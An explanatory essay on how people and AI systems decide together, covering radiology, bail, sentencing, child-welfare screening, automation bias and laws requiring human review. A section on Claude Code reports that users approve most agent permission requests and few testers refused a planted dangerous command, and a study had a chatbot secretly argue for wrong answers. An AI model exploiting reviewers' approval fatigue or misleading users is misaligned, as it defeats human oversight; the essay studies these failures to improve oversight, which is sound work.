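To find the mistake, the researchers fitted a simple model of how a radiologist revises her opinion. It uses odds, so a 20 per cent chance is odds of 1 to 4:

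log(odds after seeing the AI) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(her own odds)

The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely its estimate would be if the patient had the disease than if not. Someone who weighs everything correctly has b = 1 and d = 1. These radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of its proper weight (b was about 0.26) and their own view nearly its full weight (d was about 0.88). Suppose a radiologist thinks a patient has a 20 per cent chance of disease, then sees an AI estimate that is four times as likely in a patient with the disease as in one without it. If the AI's evidence is new to her, she should move to 50 per cent. With the weights from the experiment, she moves to about 30 per cent.

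Agarwal and colleagues call this automation neglect. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports the same neglect in a separate experiment, where people also gave weight to their own first assessments even though the AI was often more accurate. But neglect can't explain why the AI did harm, because a radiologist who merely underweights good evidence still moves in the right direction and benefits from it.

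The harm came from counting the same evidence twice, as with the loan officer and the applicant's low income. Suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance of disease at 40 per cent. The AI, which has processed the same shadow, gives 30 per cent. Only a tenth of patients have the disease, so 30 per cent looks like a warning and she raises her estimate. But she has already taken the shadow into account, and for an image with such a shadow, 30 per cent may be a reason to lower it. When the AI's estimates were between 20 and 60 per cent, radiologists on average raised theirs, although correct use of the AI would have lowered them. In 22.5 per cent of readings, treating the AI's evidence as separate would move the estimate in the wrong direction.

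In an interview in Krass (2025), *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*, Moehring said that radiologists learn over years of practice how far to trust their own reading. They had no comparable practice with this AI, though the researchers showed them 50 example X-rays with its output beforehand. The obvious next step is to test whether regular feedback would teach radiologists to use the AI better, which this experiment did not do.

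Agarwal and colleagues calculated who should read which X-rays. Their answer resembles deferral, in which the AI decides the cases where it is confident and a radiologist decides the rest. Even if missing a disease is extremely harmful, radiologists should take part in only about half the cases, and in most of those they should not see the AI's estimate. Compared with radiologists reading every X-ray, this division would reduce mistakes and save about half the cost of their time. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, the best division would send many more cases to a radiologist working with the AI.

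The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because they used AI differently. MASAI's program mostly changed who read which images, and radiologists looked at the images before seeing the program's marks. The radiologists in the chest experiment were given a probability and had to work out for themselves how much it added. Nobody has tested which of MASAI's features produced its gains, but the chest experiment gives reason to suspect that the division of work mattered more than the advice.

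### Doctors with language models

Language models can help with the much broader task of working out what is wrong with a patient from a written account. The best-known early trial is Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. In late 2023 they gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six cases adapted from real patients. Half the doctors could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference works. Markers who did not know which doctors these were awarded points for plausible diagnoses, the facts for and against each, and sensible next steps.

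In one trial, doctors with GPT-4 scored 76 per cent on diagnostic cases and doctors without it scored 74, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92. The trial is only weak evidence that doctors make the machine perform worse, though people quickly took it as proof. It had only six cases, and the result is compatible with GPT-4 having improved doctors' scores by as much as 8 points. The researchers had also carefully refined the instructions they gave GPT-4, while the doctors got no training and more than half of them used such models less than once a month or had never tried one. The marking scheme rewarded listing facts for and against each diagnosis, which probably favoured GPT-4 because it writes long, complete answers.

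Later trials have found more benefit in giving doctors a model, but not that the two together outperform the model alone. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* tested 92 doctors on patient-care decisions that may have no single right answer. Doctors with GPT-4 scored about 6.5 points higher than those with only conventional resources, and took about two minutes longer per case. Their scores were about the same as those of GPT-4 alone.

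*From Tool to Teammate* (2025) followed up the puzzling result of Goh and colleagues' trial by changing how doctors used the model, this time with seventy clinicians. The doctor and a customised GPT-4 assessed the case independently, and the model then summarised where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians who saw the model's opinion before giving their own scored 85 per cent, those who gave theirs first scored 82, and those with conventional resources scored 75. The model alone scored 90. The trial was too small to tell whether the order mattered or whether the model alone was really better than doctors working with it.

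Doctors can get much more out of a model than they did in 2023 if somebody designs how they work with it, though the model alone still does at least as well on paper. Part of the improvement could come from doctors copying a strong model. Sánchez cites a trial in which doctors trained in AI were still misled by the model's wrong advice.

All three trials used written cases, which removes much of a doctor's advantage. A clinician had already questioned and examined the patient and decided which facts were worth recording. A doctor in the room may discover a new drug that the patient forgot to mention, or a symptom they were too embarrassed to describe. GPT-4's score of 92 per cent on six edited cases is weak evidence of how it would have managed if no clinician had first gathered and selected the facts. All three trials also used versions of a model that is now several generations old.

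### Bail and the missing outcomes

American judges decide within minutes whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. New York law required judges there to consider only the risk that the defendant would fail to return to court. Judging that risk means making a prediction, so it looks like a good job for a machine. Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, tested one on the records of more than 750,000 New York defendants.

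The researchers could not know what a jailed defendant would have done if released. He may have been riskier than released defendants with the same age, charge and criminal record, because the judge also saw him in court and may have jailed him for seeming drunk or threatening a witness. Assuming that he would have behaved like those defendants would make a program that recommends releasing him look better than it is. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. Agarwal and colleagues avoided it by having specialists read every X-ray, but no panel can determine whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court.

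The bail researchers avoided part of the problem by comparing strict and lenient judges who handled similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each see 1,000 people. The lenient judge jails 100 and releases 900, of whom 135 fail to return. The strict judge jails 200 and releases 800, of whom 112 fail to return. The program then picks 100 more people to jail from the lenient judge's 900, and the researchers don't have to guess how those people would have behaved because all 900 were released. If 45 of those 100 had failed to return, 90 failures remain. That is 22 fewer than under the strict judge, with the same number of people in jail.

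The method can estimate only the effect of jailing more people than the lenient judges did. To estimate the effect of releasing people whom every judge would jail, the researchers had to make assumptions. With those assumptions, they calculated that the program could cut failures to return by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or cut the number in jail by up to 41.9 per cent without increasing failures to return.

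They also trained a program to copy the judges, and it did better than the judges themselves, as had happened with Dawes's graduate admissions. What judges noticed in the courtroom seems to have misled them more often than it helped. The potential gains are very large, but they come from a simulation in which a program decided alone, whereas courts that adopted risk scores gave them to judges as advice.

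### Judges who override the score

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied judges who could follow or override an algorithm's bail recommendations. The researchers used differences between judges to estimate the outcomes they could not observe. They found that 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of those judges' overrides were no better than random choices.

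The other 10 per cent of judges did better than the algorithm, and their decisions were also fairer by the researchers' measure. They seem to have made more use of relevant facts the algorithm lacked, and to have reacted less to striking events. Their colleagues seem to have often made exceptions without good reason.

A court that abolished overrides would therefore improve most judges' decisions but lose the useful overrides of a few. It could try to let only the good judges override, but identifying them takes many cases and the same careful statistics, because an ordinary tally of a judge's results leaves out everyone she jailed. Judges can't easily tell which group they belong to. A judge may read in the newspaper that someone she released has committed a serious crime, but nothing tells her when she has needlessly jailed someone who would have returned to court. This lopsided feedback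 may help explain why many judges overreact to striking cases.

### Sentencing in Virginia

A judge who departs from a risk score in sentencing is not necessarily making a mistake. Virginia introduced a score to help judges keep the least dangerous quarter of prison-bound, non-violent offenders out of prison. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac (2024) compared sentences and reoffending before and after such scores were introduced in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*.

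Judges responded to the risk scores by giving longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores. But Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

Age is part of the explanation. Young people reoffend more, so youth raises the score. Judges have long treated youth as a reason for mercy, because they consider a 19-year-old less to blame than a 40-year-old who did the same thing. They kept giving young defendants lighter sentences despite their high scores. This is poor as a forecast of reoffending, but the judges were also weighing how much punishment someone deserved, which the score did not measure.

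Stevenson and Doleac suggest that earlier researchers may have exaggerated judges' prediction errors for this reason. The warning applies to any study that treats disagreement with a score as error, though less to studies of bail in New York, where the law gave judges a narrow aim. Even there, judges may have had other aims. Virginia could probably have gained more from its scores by making judges follow them, but young people would have received longer sentences. Whether the gain would justify those sentences is a value judgement, separate from the question in the COMPAS dispute of how to distribute errors between groups.

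### Child-welfare calls in Pennsylvania

A public office in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provides the most encouraging example of people resisting a machine. When somebody calls to report that a child may be at risk, a screener decides whether to send an investigator. Since 2016, screeners have seen a score from 1 to 20, which a program calculates from the family's public records to estimate the risk of serious trouble later, such as the county removing the child from home. The county expects an investigation for the highest scores, and a screener who disagrees needs a supervisor's approval.

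For a time, a technical fault fed the tool some wrong information, so screeners saw scores that were too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) used this as a natural experiment, recalculating the scores correctly and comparing them with the ones on the screen. Screeners had changed their decisions when the tool was introduced, so they were paying attention to it. But they were less likely to follow a wrong score than a right one, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

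The screeners could do this because they had heard the caller and could look through the family's records themselves. If the score was low because the program had missed earlier reports, a screener might have those reports in front of her. Under full automation, the faulty scores would have been used in decisions without this check.

The study measured whether screeners noticed a calculation error, which is a narrower skill than knowing which children are in danger. The corrected score is itself only a prediction. If the program, working properly, underestimates the danger to some kinds of children, a screener who trusts it will count as having made no error. Later records cannot fully show which children were in danger, because the county decides when to remove a child and learns much less about families it never visits.

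### Comparing the cases

| Decision | What people knew that the machine did not | Who decided | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast screening | A few things, such as symptoms the woman reported | Radiologists, with the program deciding how many | Cancers found, and missed within two years |
| Chest X-rays | The clinical history, in half the conditions | A radiologist who saw the AI's estimate | Agreement with five specialists |
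| Written medical cases | Nothing about the patient | A doctor who could consult a model | Marks for written answers |
| Bail | What happened in court | A judge who could override | Behaviour of people awaiting trial at home |
| Sentencing | The whole case, including blame | A judge who could ignore the score | Reoffending |
| Child-welfare calls | The caller's account | A screener, sometimes with a supervisor | Agreement with the corrected score |

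Extra information isn't enough by itself. Bail judges had plenty, but nine in ten made matters worse when they acted on it. The Allegheny screeners had an easier job in one respect, because they could check signs of a data fault against the file, whereas a judge who thinks a defendant looks untrustworthy has no way to check that impression.

None of these settings gave people prompt and complete feedback on their disagreements with the machine. Radiologists in a screening programme come closest, since a biopsy soon shows whether a woman they recalled has cancer, but they can wait two years to learn about one they sent home. An office could improve feedback with little effort by recording what the person and the machine each recommended before the final decision. Even perfect records, though, would not show what a jailed defendant would have done if released, or what a visit would have found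 in a family nobody visited. Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trusting intuition are therefore hardest to meet where judges and officials have the most power over other people's lives.

The clearest success, MASAI, also had the most carefully planned division of work. Its designers chose in advance which examinations needed a second reader and when radiologists would see the program's marks. In the courts, designers mostly added a number to the judge's papers and left her to decide how to use it. That comparison isn't a fair test of planning, because tumours are easier to define than deserved punishment, and because a judge's decision to release a defendant can affect whether he reoffends, whereas a doctor's decision to send a patient home doesn't affect whether a cancer grows.

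The outcomes differ just as much in how closely they reflect what people want. Finding more cancers usually helps patients, but the purpose of screening is to prevent deaths, which MASAI did not measure. Marks for a written diagnosis are an even less direct measure of whether patients recover. In Virginia, a judge could have reduced reoffending by imprisoning more teenagers, and a researcher looking only at reoffending would have concluded that the judge was using the score better.

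## Why do people miss machine errors, and can laws requiring human review help?

People often miss a machine's mistakes even when their job is to look for them. In an experiment by Biro and colleagues, physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients in which the researchers had planted errors. The physicians caught between a quarter and a third of the errors, whether the message said something false or left something out, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026).

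People sometimes miss machine errors because they lack time, like the programmers who had twice as much code to review. But people also miss errors when they have enough time. Lawmakers in Europe and elsewhere rely on human review to protect against bad automated decisions, so they need to know why it fails.

### Trusting the machine too much

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion when it is wrong, or to miss what it fails to flag. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* calls the first an error of commission and the second an error of omission. A doctor makes an error of commission if she prescribes the wrong drug because software recommended it, and an error of omission if she overlooks a dangerous drug combination because no warning appeared.

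In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues measured errors of commission. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists thought came from a new AI product but the researchers had made up. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to win the radiologists' trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. Sánchez gives the share of mammograms the radiologists rated correctly.

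| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong. These figures compare ratings made with correct and incorrect suggestions, so part of each gap comes from correct suggestions improving accuracy.

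A smaller study had a better baseline because the same people also read the images without AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes this 2026 pilot, in which ten readers examined 60 cases alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. Of the 14 cancers the tool missed, the median reader found 71 per cent when working alone but only 39 per cent with the tool. False alarms did not reduce accuracy in this way. In healthy cases that the tool had wrongly marked, readers were right 39 per cent of the time with it and 21 per cent without it. A reader can examine a marked area and reject the mark, but she has no reason to look again when the tool marks nothing.

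Eye-tracking showed that readers looked only slightly less closely when they had the tool. AuntMinnie reports that they looked for 0.02 seconds less at cancers the tool had missed, while the conference abstract *Automation bias in action* (2026) links the same difference to false alarms.

People trained to evaluate AI output can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically, and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o if they wished. Half of the physicians received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases. They scored 73.3 per cent, against 84.9 per cent for the others, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment.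 If the whole gap came from the three flawed cases, it averaged about 28 points in each. Because all the physicians had been trained, the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

People also defer more when an answer is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. This is a problem if human review is meant mainly for difficult cases.

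### Looking for something rare

A reviewer who doesn't trust the machine at all can still miss its errors if they are rare. Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for a target. People missed 7 per cent of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did (described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*). Researchers have since found the same effect in trained radiologists and airport security staff, and have had little success in reducing it (*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reviews their attempts).

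People may miss machine errors partly because they require stronger evidence when they expect to find none. Suppose a reviewer flags a decision only if she thinks it is more likely wrong than right. If half of the decisions are wrong, slight evidence is enough. If one in a hundred is wrong, the odds start at 1 to 99, so she needs evidence that is 99 times as likely to appear in a wrong decision as in a right one. Her rule makes sense if a missed error and a false alarm are equally bad. If a missed error is 99 times as bad, she should flag a decision on slight evidence, just as she would if half of the decisions were wrong.

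Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, analyse the effect as a shift of this sort in people's standards. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people with targets in either 10 or 50 per cent of images and attributed the misses mainly to inattention. If they are right, telling reviewers to be more suspicious won't help much, because a reviewer whose mind has wandered isn't applying any standard.

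Either way, a better machine is harder to check. Suppose Wolfe's figures also held for a reviewer of 10,000 decisions. She would catch 4,650 errors and miss 350 if the machine were wrong half the time, but catch 70 and miss 30 if it were wrong 1 per cent of the time. The public is much better off with the second machine, but she would have to read about 143 decisions for every error she caught, up from about two, and her employer may question whether she is needed.

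People who watch a machine while it acts have the same difficulty. In an experiment at Volvo Cars, almost 30 per cent of people let a semi-autonomous car drive into an object on the road, according to The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*.

### Seeing the machine's answer first

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees. In a 1974 demonstration, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed people a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked them what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median guess was 25 per cent after a 10 and 45 per cent after a 65. Nobody could have thought the wheel's number was evidence about the United Nations, so anchoring doesn't require trust. A reviewer who intends to judge a case independently may therefore still stay too close to the machine's number.

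Researchers have begun to measure anchoring in radiology. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive* describes a study in which six breast radiologists read 200 examinations without AI, with an AI's ratings, and with those ratings plus coloured maps showing what the AI had relied on. The researchers secretly moved 30 per cent of the ratings by one category, an error small enough to look plausible. The radiologists followed some of the wrong ratings. The article suggests that radiologists record their own impression of each image before they see the AI's output.

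Recording one's own answer before seeing the machine's has a drawback. In Campagner and colleagues' studies, doctors had to answer first, and many then kept a wrong answer when the AI was right. Seeing the machine's answer first improves a person's guess when that answer is close to the truth. Answering first is therefore most useful when the machine is often wrong or when its rare errors are very harmful.

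### Approving an agent's requests

AI agents create a new version of this problem because they can ask for permission dozens of times in one session. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask most users before running a command that might do damage. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of these requests.

Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the 97 per cent doesn't prove that anyone was careless. But when Claude Code showed users a plan for a piece of work, they rejected 39 per cent of the time. A plan describes something the user cares about, while a permission request interrupts her to ask about a technical detail. (Some users may also have rejected plans as a matter of taste, without finding an error.)

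Anthropic also paid for a direct test. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through, the vendor replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. About 17 per cent refused when it appeared early in a session, compared with about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more requests. This drop is consistent with approval fatigue, but the testers with long sessions may have been less careful from the start.

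An automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89.0 per cent), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers rejected only six that the check had allowed, so requiring both the check and a person's approval would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 per cent.

Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most requests with the automated check, which became the default for many users in August 2026. The testers had none of their own work at risk, and people guarding their own files may be more careful. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the check blocks harmless commands, and a check that blocked every command would catch all the dangerous ones. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with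 the automated check. But users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

About 62 per cent of users had already bypassed Claude Code's requests for approval at some point, or told it not to ask again about shell commands, which can change almost anything on a computer. Some paid reviewers take shortcuts too. *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop* (McClune, 2026) cites a report that several contractors hired by OpenAI to grade its models' answers lost their jobs for getting an AI to do the grading.

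Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. That may work better than reviewing everything, because someone who receives two requests a day is less likely to start approving them out of habit.

### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave, of the Wharton business school, coined the term "cognitive surrender" in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026) for adopting an AI's answer as one's own with little or no scrutiny. They distinguish it from using a calculator, where the person hands over one task but stays in charge of the reasoning.

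Shaw and Nave tested it with questions that tempt people into a wrong answer. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Some participants worked alone, and others could ask a chatbot. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to give the correct answer to some questions and to argue confidently for the tempting wrong answer to others. They tested 359 people in a laboratory and later repeated the test online with 450, some of whom received money for correct answers and learned after each question whether they had been right.

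| Share of correct answers | Without AI | AI available and right | AI available and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Online, no rewards or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Online, with rewards and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

In the laboratory, people consulted the chatbot on just over half of the questions. When they consulted it and its answer was wrong, they followed it about 80 per cent of the time. They were also more confident than people without the chatbot (77 against 65 on a 100-point scale), although about half of its answers were wrong.

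The 80 per cent figure probably overstates how often people surrendered to the chatbot. Its wrong answer was the one people tend to reach by themselves, and those working alone got more than half of the questions wrong. Some participants may have thought about the question and made the usual mistake before seeing that the chatbot agreed. The fall from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent is a better measure of the harm because it excludes mistakes people would have made without the chatbot.

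Rewards and feedback raised the share of wrong answers that people rejected after consulting the chatbot from 20 to 42 per cent. But they improved people's work without AI even more, because people were trying harder at everything. Wrong advice still lowered scores by at least as much, leaving people about 19 points below their score without AI when there were rewards, compared with 12 points when there were none.

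Deferring to an AI can be a good policy for someone who only wants the right answer. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) accepts that deferring may be entirely rational in structured tasks where the AI is more accurate. But it becomes a problem when an organisation counts the same person as a safeguard, because someone who accepts every answer catches none of the AI's errors.

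### Rejecting good advice

People also ignore machines that are better than they are. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to make forecasts, such as how well business students would do, and let them choose between their own forecasts and a statistical model's. People who had watched the model work, and had seen it make mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human forecaster. They seemed to forgive a person's mistakes more easily. The researchers called this algorithm aversion.

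Other research has found the opposite. Shaw and Nave cite a 2019 paper by Logg, Minson and Moore in which people often preferred an algorithm's judgement to a person's on structured tasks. These findings could both be true if people trust a machine until they see it fail. Consistent with this, Dratsch's radiologists, who followed so much bad advice, had first seen ten correct suggestions in a row. But this can't fully explain the results, because the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment gave an AI too little weight without first seeing it fail.

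People who see a machine make errors don't always reject its advice entirely. In Shaw and Nave's online experiment, participants given rewards and feedback rejected more of the chatbot's wrong answers and followed slightly more of its right ones, 92 per cent rather than 88. They could check each answer by doing the sum. Someone judging a forecast usually can't check it, so she can only adjust how much she trusts the machine in general.

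Adjusting how much people trust a machine is a crude remedy, because overruling a good machine at random introduces more errors than it corrects. A warning to trust the machine less helps only people who have some way of finding its mistakes.

### Bainbridge's ironies and the loss of skill

The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge foresaw much of this in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, which dealt mainly with industrial plants. Plant designers often regarded human operators as unreliable and tried to replace them. The designers then left operators the tasks they could not automate, and asked them to watch the automatic system and take over if it failed.

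Bainbridge thought that monitoring an automated system was close to the worst job one could give a person. Even well-motivated operators can't keep their attention on a display where almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour. If the computer makes better decisions than they can, they can't check that each one is right, only whether the result looks acceptable. They also lose their skills through lack of practice, yet they have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong and the job is harder than normal. The early operators could draw on years of manual work, but their successors would never have done any. She added that, ironically, the most reliable systems, which rarely need a person, may require the most spending on training.

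The evidence on watching for rare events supports her. Deskilling, or losing a skill by leaving the work to a machine, is harder to study because researchers have to observe people working without the machine after they have got used to it. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues did this in a 2025 study of four Polish centres where experienced doctors had started using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after, a fall of about a fifth.

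Chance alone would rarely produce such a drop, but the study was observational, so something besides the use of AI may have changed. The later patients may have had fewer growths. The centres also did many more examinations in the second period, counting those with AI, so the doctors may have been busier or more tired. Three months seems a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill, and they may have just looked less carefully without the usual help. Shaw and Nave cite the study as showing that repeated deference to AI can erode unaided performance. That is a reasonable suspicion, but Budzyń and his colleagues did not measure how much the doctors had deferred.

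Even if the loss is real, patients may still gain overall. In the separate trial that Sánchez describes, AI raised the detection rate by 14.4 points. If this gain and the loss both applied in one hospital, patients would be better off on average as long as doctors used the AI in more than about 30 per cent of examinations. The loss matters most when the AI is unavailable, or when the doctor's job is to notice what it has missed.

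Beginners may respond differently. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better colonoscopies than those who had trained without it. This is weak evidence, because the study looked back at the records of only six doctors, but a tool that points out growths could plausibly teach a novice to recognise them while making an expert lazy. Norwegian researchers have since run a prospective trial with doctors at several levels of experience (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). Its results deserve more weight than those of either of these studies, because a prospective trial plans its measurements before following the doctors.

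Airlines already encourage pilots to fly by hand now and then so they don't lose their skills, according to The Straits Times.

### What European law will require

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, makes human oversight a duty for "high-risk" systems. These include many of the systems that employers use to select staff, banks use to assess borrowers and public offices use to award benefits. Under Article 14, the developer must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, an overseer must be able to:

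- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for signs that it is malfunctioning;
- stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop it safely, with a stop button or something similar.

Another article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. If a system identifies people from a distance, such as by their faces, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

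None of this applies yet. The duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force that July postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

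Article 14 addresses several real causes of failure. It rules out overseers who are useless because they can't interpret a score or have no authority to reject it. It does less to ensure that overseers pay attention. The Pakistani physicians had learned about the weaknesses of AI and still followed bad advice, so awareness of automation bias offers only modest protection. Claude Code's testers could refuse a dangerous command with one click, but 86 per cent of them didn't. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer has to catch. McClune complains that nobody explains how to provide or enforce such oversight, and that workplaces penalise people who use their power to override.

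Other governments are making similar rules. According to the World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment*, Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, forbids obstructing or disabling the mechanisms people use to control AI, and Malaysia has proposed a right to have a machine's decision reviewed by someone with the competence and authority to overrule it. Several American states, including Maryland and Texas, are building human review into new frameworks for AI in public offices.

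### False reassurance and misplaced blame

The American scholar Ben Green argued in 2022 that rules requiring human review can do more harm than good. He examined 41 policies that require people to oversee governments' algorithms, and compared the oversight required with what people can do in experiments. He concluded that people mostly can't provide that oversight. He also argued that the promise of oversight makes it easier for a government to adopt a flawed algorithm, because officials can answer criticism by pointing to the person who has the final say.

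Green's argument depends on what would happen without the rule. If a city would use a faulty program anyway, a weak reviewer is better than none. But if the city could win approval for the program only by promising human review, the promise gets the program adopted without making it safe. This second case is plausible for controversial tools, such as those that help decide who stays in jail, but it is hard to measure how often it happens.

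Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, similarly fears that oversight in American public offices will become "procedural theater". He reports that in his own experiments, people who received direct answers from an AI relied on it more over time and later missed even obvious errors. An office that judges a tool by how much time it saves would count the period when this happened as a success.

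The reviewer may also take the blame for errors she had little chance of preventing. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this the "moral crumple zone" in 2019. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a complicated automated system, Elish wrote, the human may become the part that "bears the brunt of the moral and legal responsibilities when the overall system malfunctions".

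In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software detected her more than five seconds before the impact but failed to identify her, and Uber had disabled automatic emergency braking while the software was driving. The safety driver was looking at her phone. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. She was partly to blame, since watching the road was her job. But Uber had put her alone in a car where she very rarely had to step in, much like the arrangement Bainbridge had warned about 35 years earlier.

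### What human review can still do

Human review can correct machine errors. The World Economic Forum cites a study of more than 32,000 medical scans in which radiologists overrode an AI tool about 2 per cent of the time and were right in nearly nine cases out of ten. They made roughly 640 overrides, about 570 right and 70 wrong, which raised accuracy by about one and a half percentage points. Hundreds of those scans showed blood clots that the AI had missed. The figures don't include the AI errors that the radiologists failed to catch.

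The radiologists could look at the scan themselves, as the child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County could look at the family's records. The strongest argument for keeping people involved is that they can bring in information the machine lacks. A user who gets a permission request in the middle of a programming session has much less information to judge by.

Requiring human review can also make someone answerable for the decision. The World Economic Forum gives the example of a bank manager in Kuala Lumpur whom regulators hold responsible for a lending model's mistakes. She questions the model, flags suspicious results and takes charge of correcting them. If the bank gave her the same responsibility but no time to investigate and no power to change anything, she would be in Elish's crumple zone, blamed for mistakes she could not prevent. A law that makes a named person responsible must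 therefore give that person the time and power to act, and should leave the organisation liable as well.

Appeals avoid some of the difficulties of routine checking. An official who reviews every decision has to search for rare errors, while one who hears an appeal is told which decision somebody believes is wrong and why. Errors are probably much more common among appealed decisions, so the official has less reason to drift into approving everything. Appeals still miss people who don't complain, but the evidence on vigilance gives no reason to think that officials who hear appeals would be as inattentive as those who check routine decisions.

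Lawmakers could also require organisations to show that their reviewers catch errors. An office could adapt Anthropic's experiment by slipping decisions with known errors into the normal workload and counting how many its staff notice. A hundred such decisions would be enough for a rough estimate. If the reviewers caught 14, their true detection rate would probably be between 8 and 22 per cent, and the office could no longer call them an effective safeguard. The office would have to tell staff that it runs such tests, and it would have to remove the planted cases before they affected anyone.

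Green similarly proposes that a government agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all, and produce evidence that people can oversee it as promised, before the public or its representatives decide whether to allow it. Defenders of review have little reason to object to testing, because reviewers who catch errors would pass. But the test would cover only the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant, and it couldn't settle cases where people disagree about whether the decision was wrong.

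## How can collaboration be designed to use both well?

Most experiments find that people and machines together don't make better decisions than the better of the two alone, even though they are good at different things. Giving a person a machine's advice evidently isn't enough to combine their strengths, so an organisation that wants to combine them has to decide who does what, build a process around that and test whether it works. Kasparov drew a similar lesson when he credited the amateurs' freestyle chess win to their process.

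The argument for collaboration depends on people still having strengths worth combining with those of machines. They clearly do on some tasks, but this changes as machines improve, so a design that works now may not be worth keeping a year later.

### High automation and high control

In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman (2020) says he thinks Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale has misled designers by implying that more automation always means less human control. He treats automation and control as separate quantities and says designers should usually aim for a lot of both. For example, a phone camera sets the focus and exposure automatically, but the person holding it sees the picture in advance, decides when to take it, and can touch the screen to move the focus.

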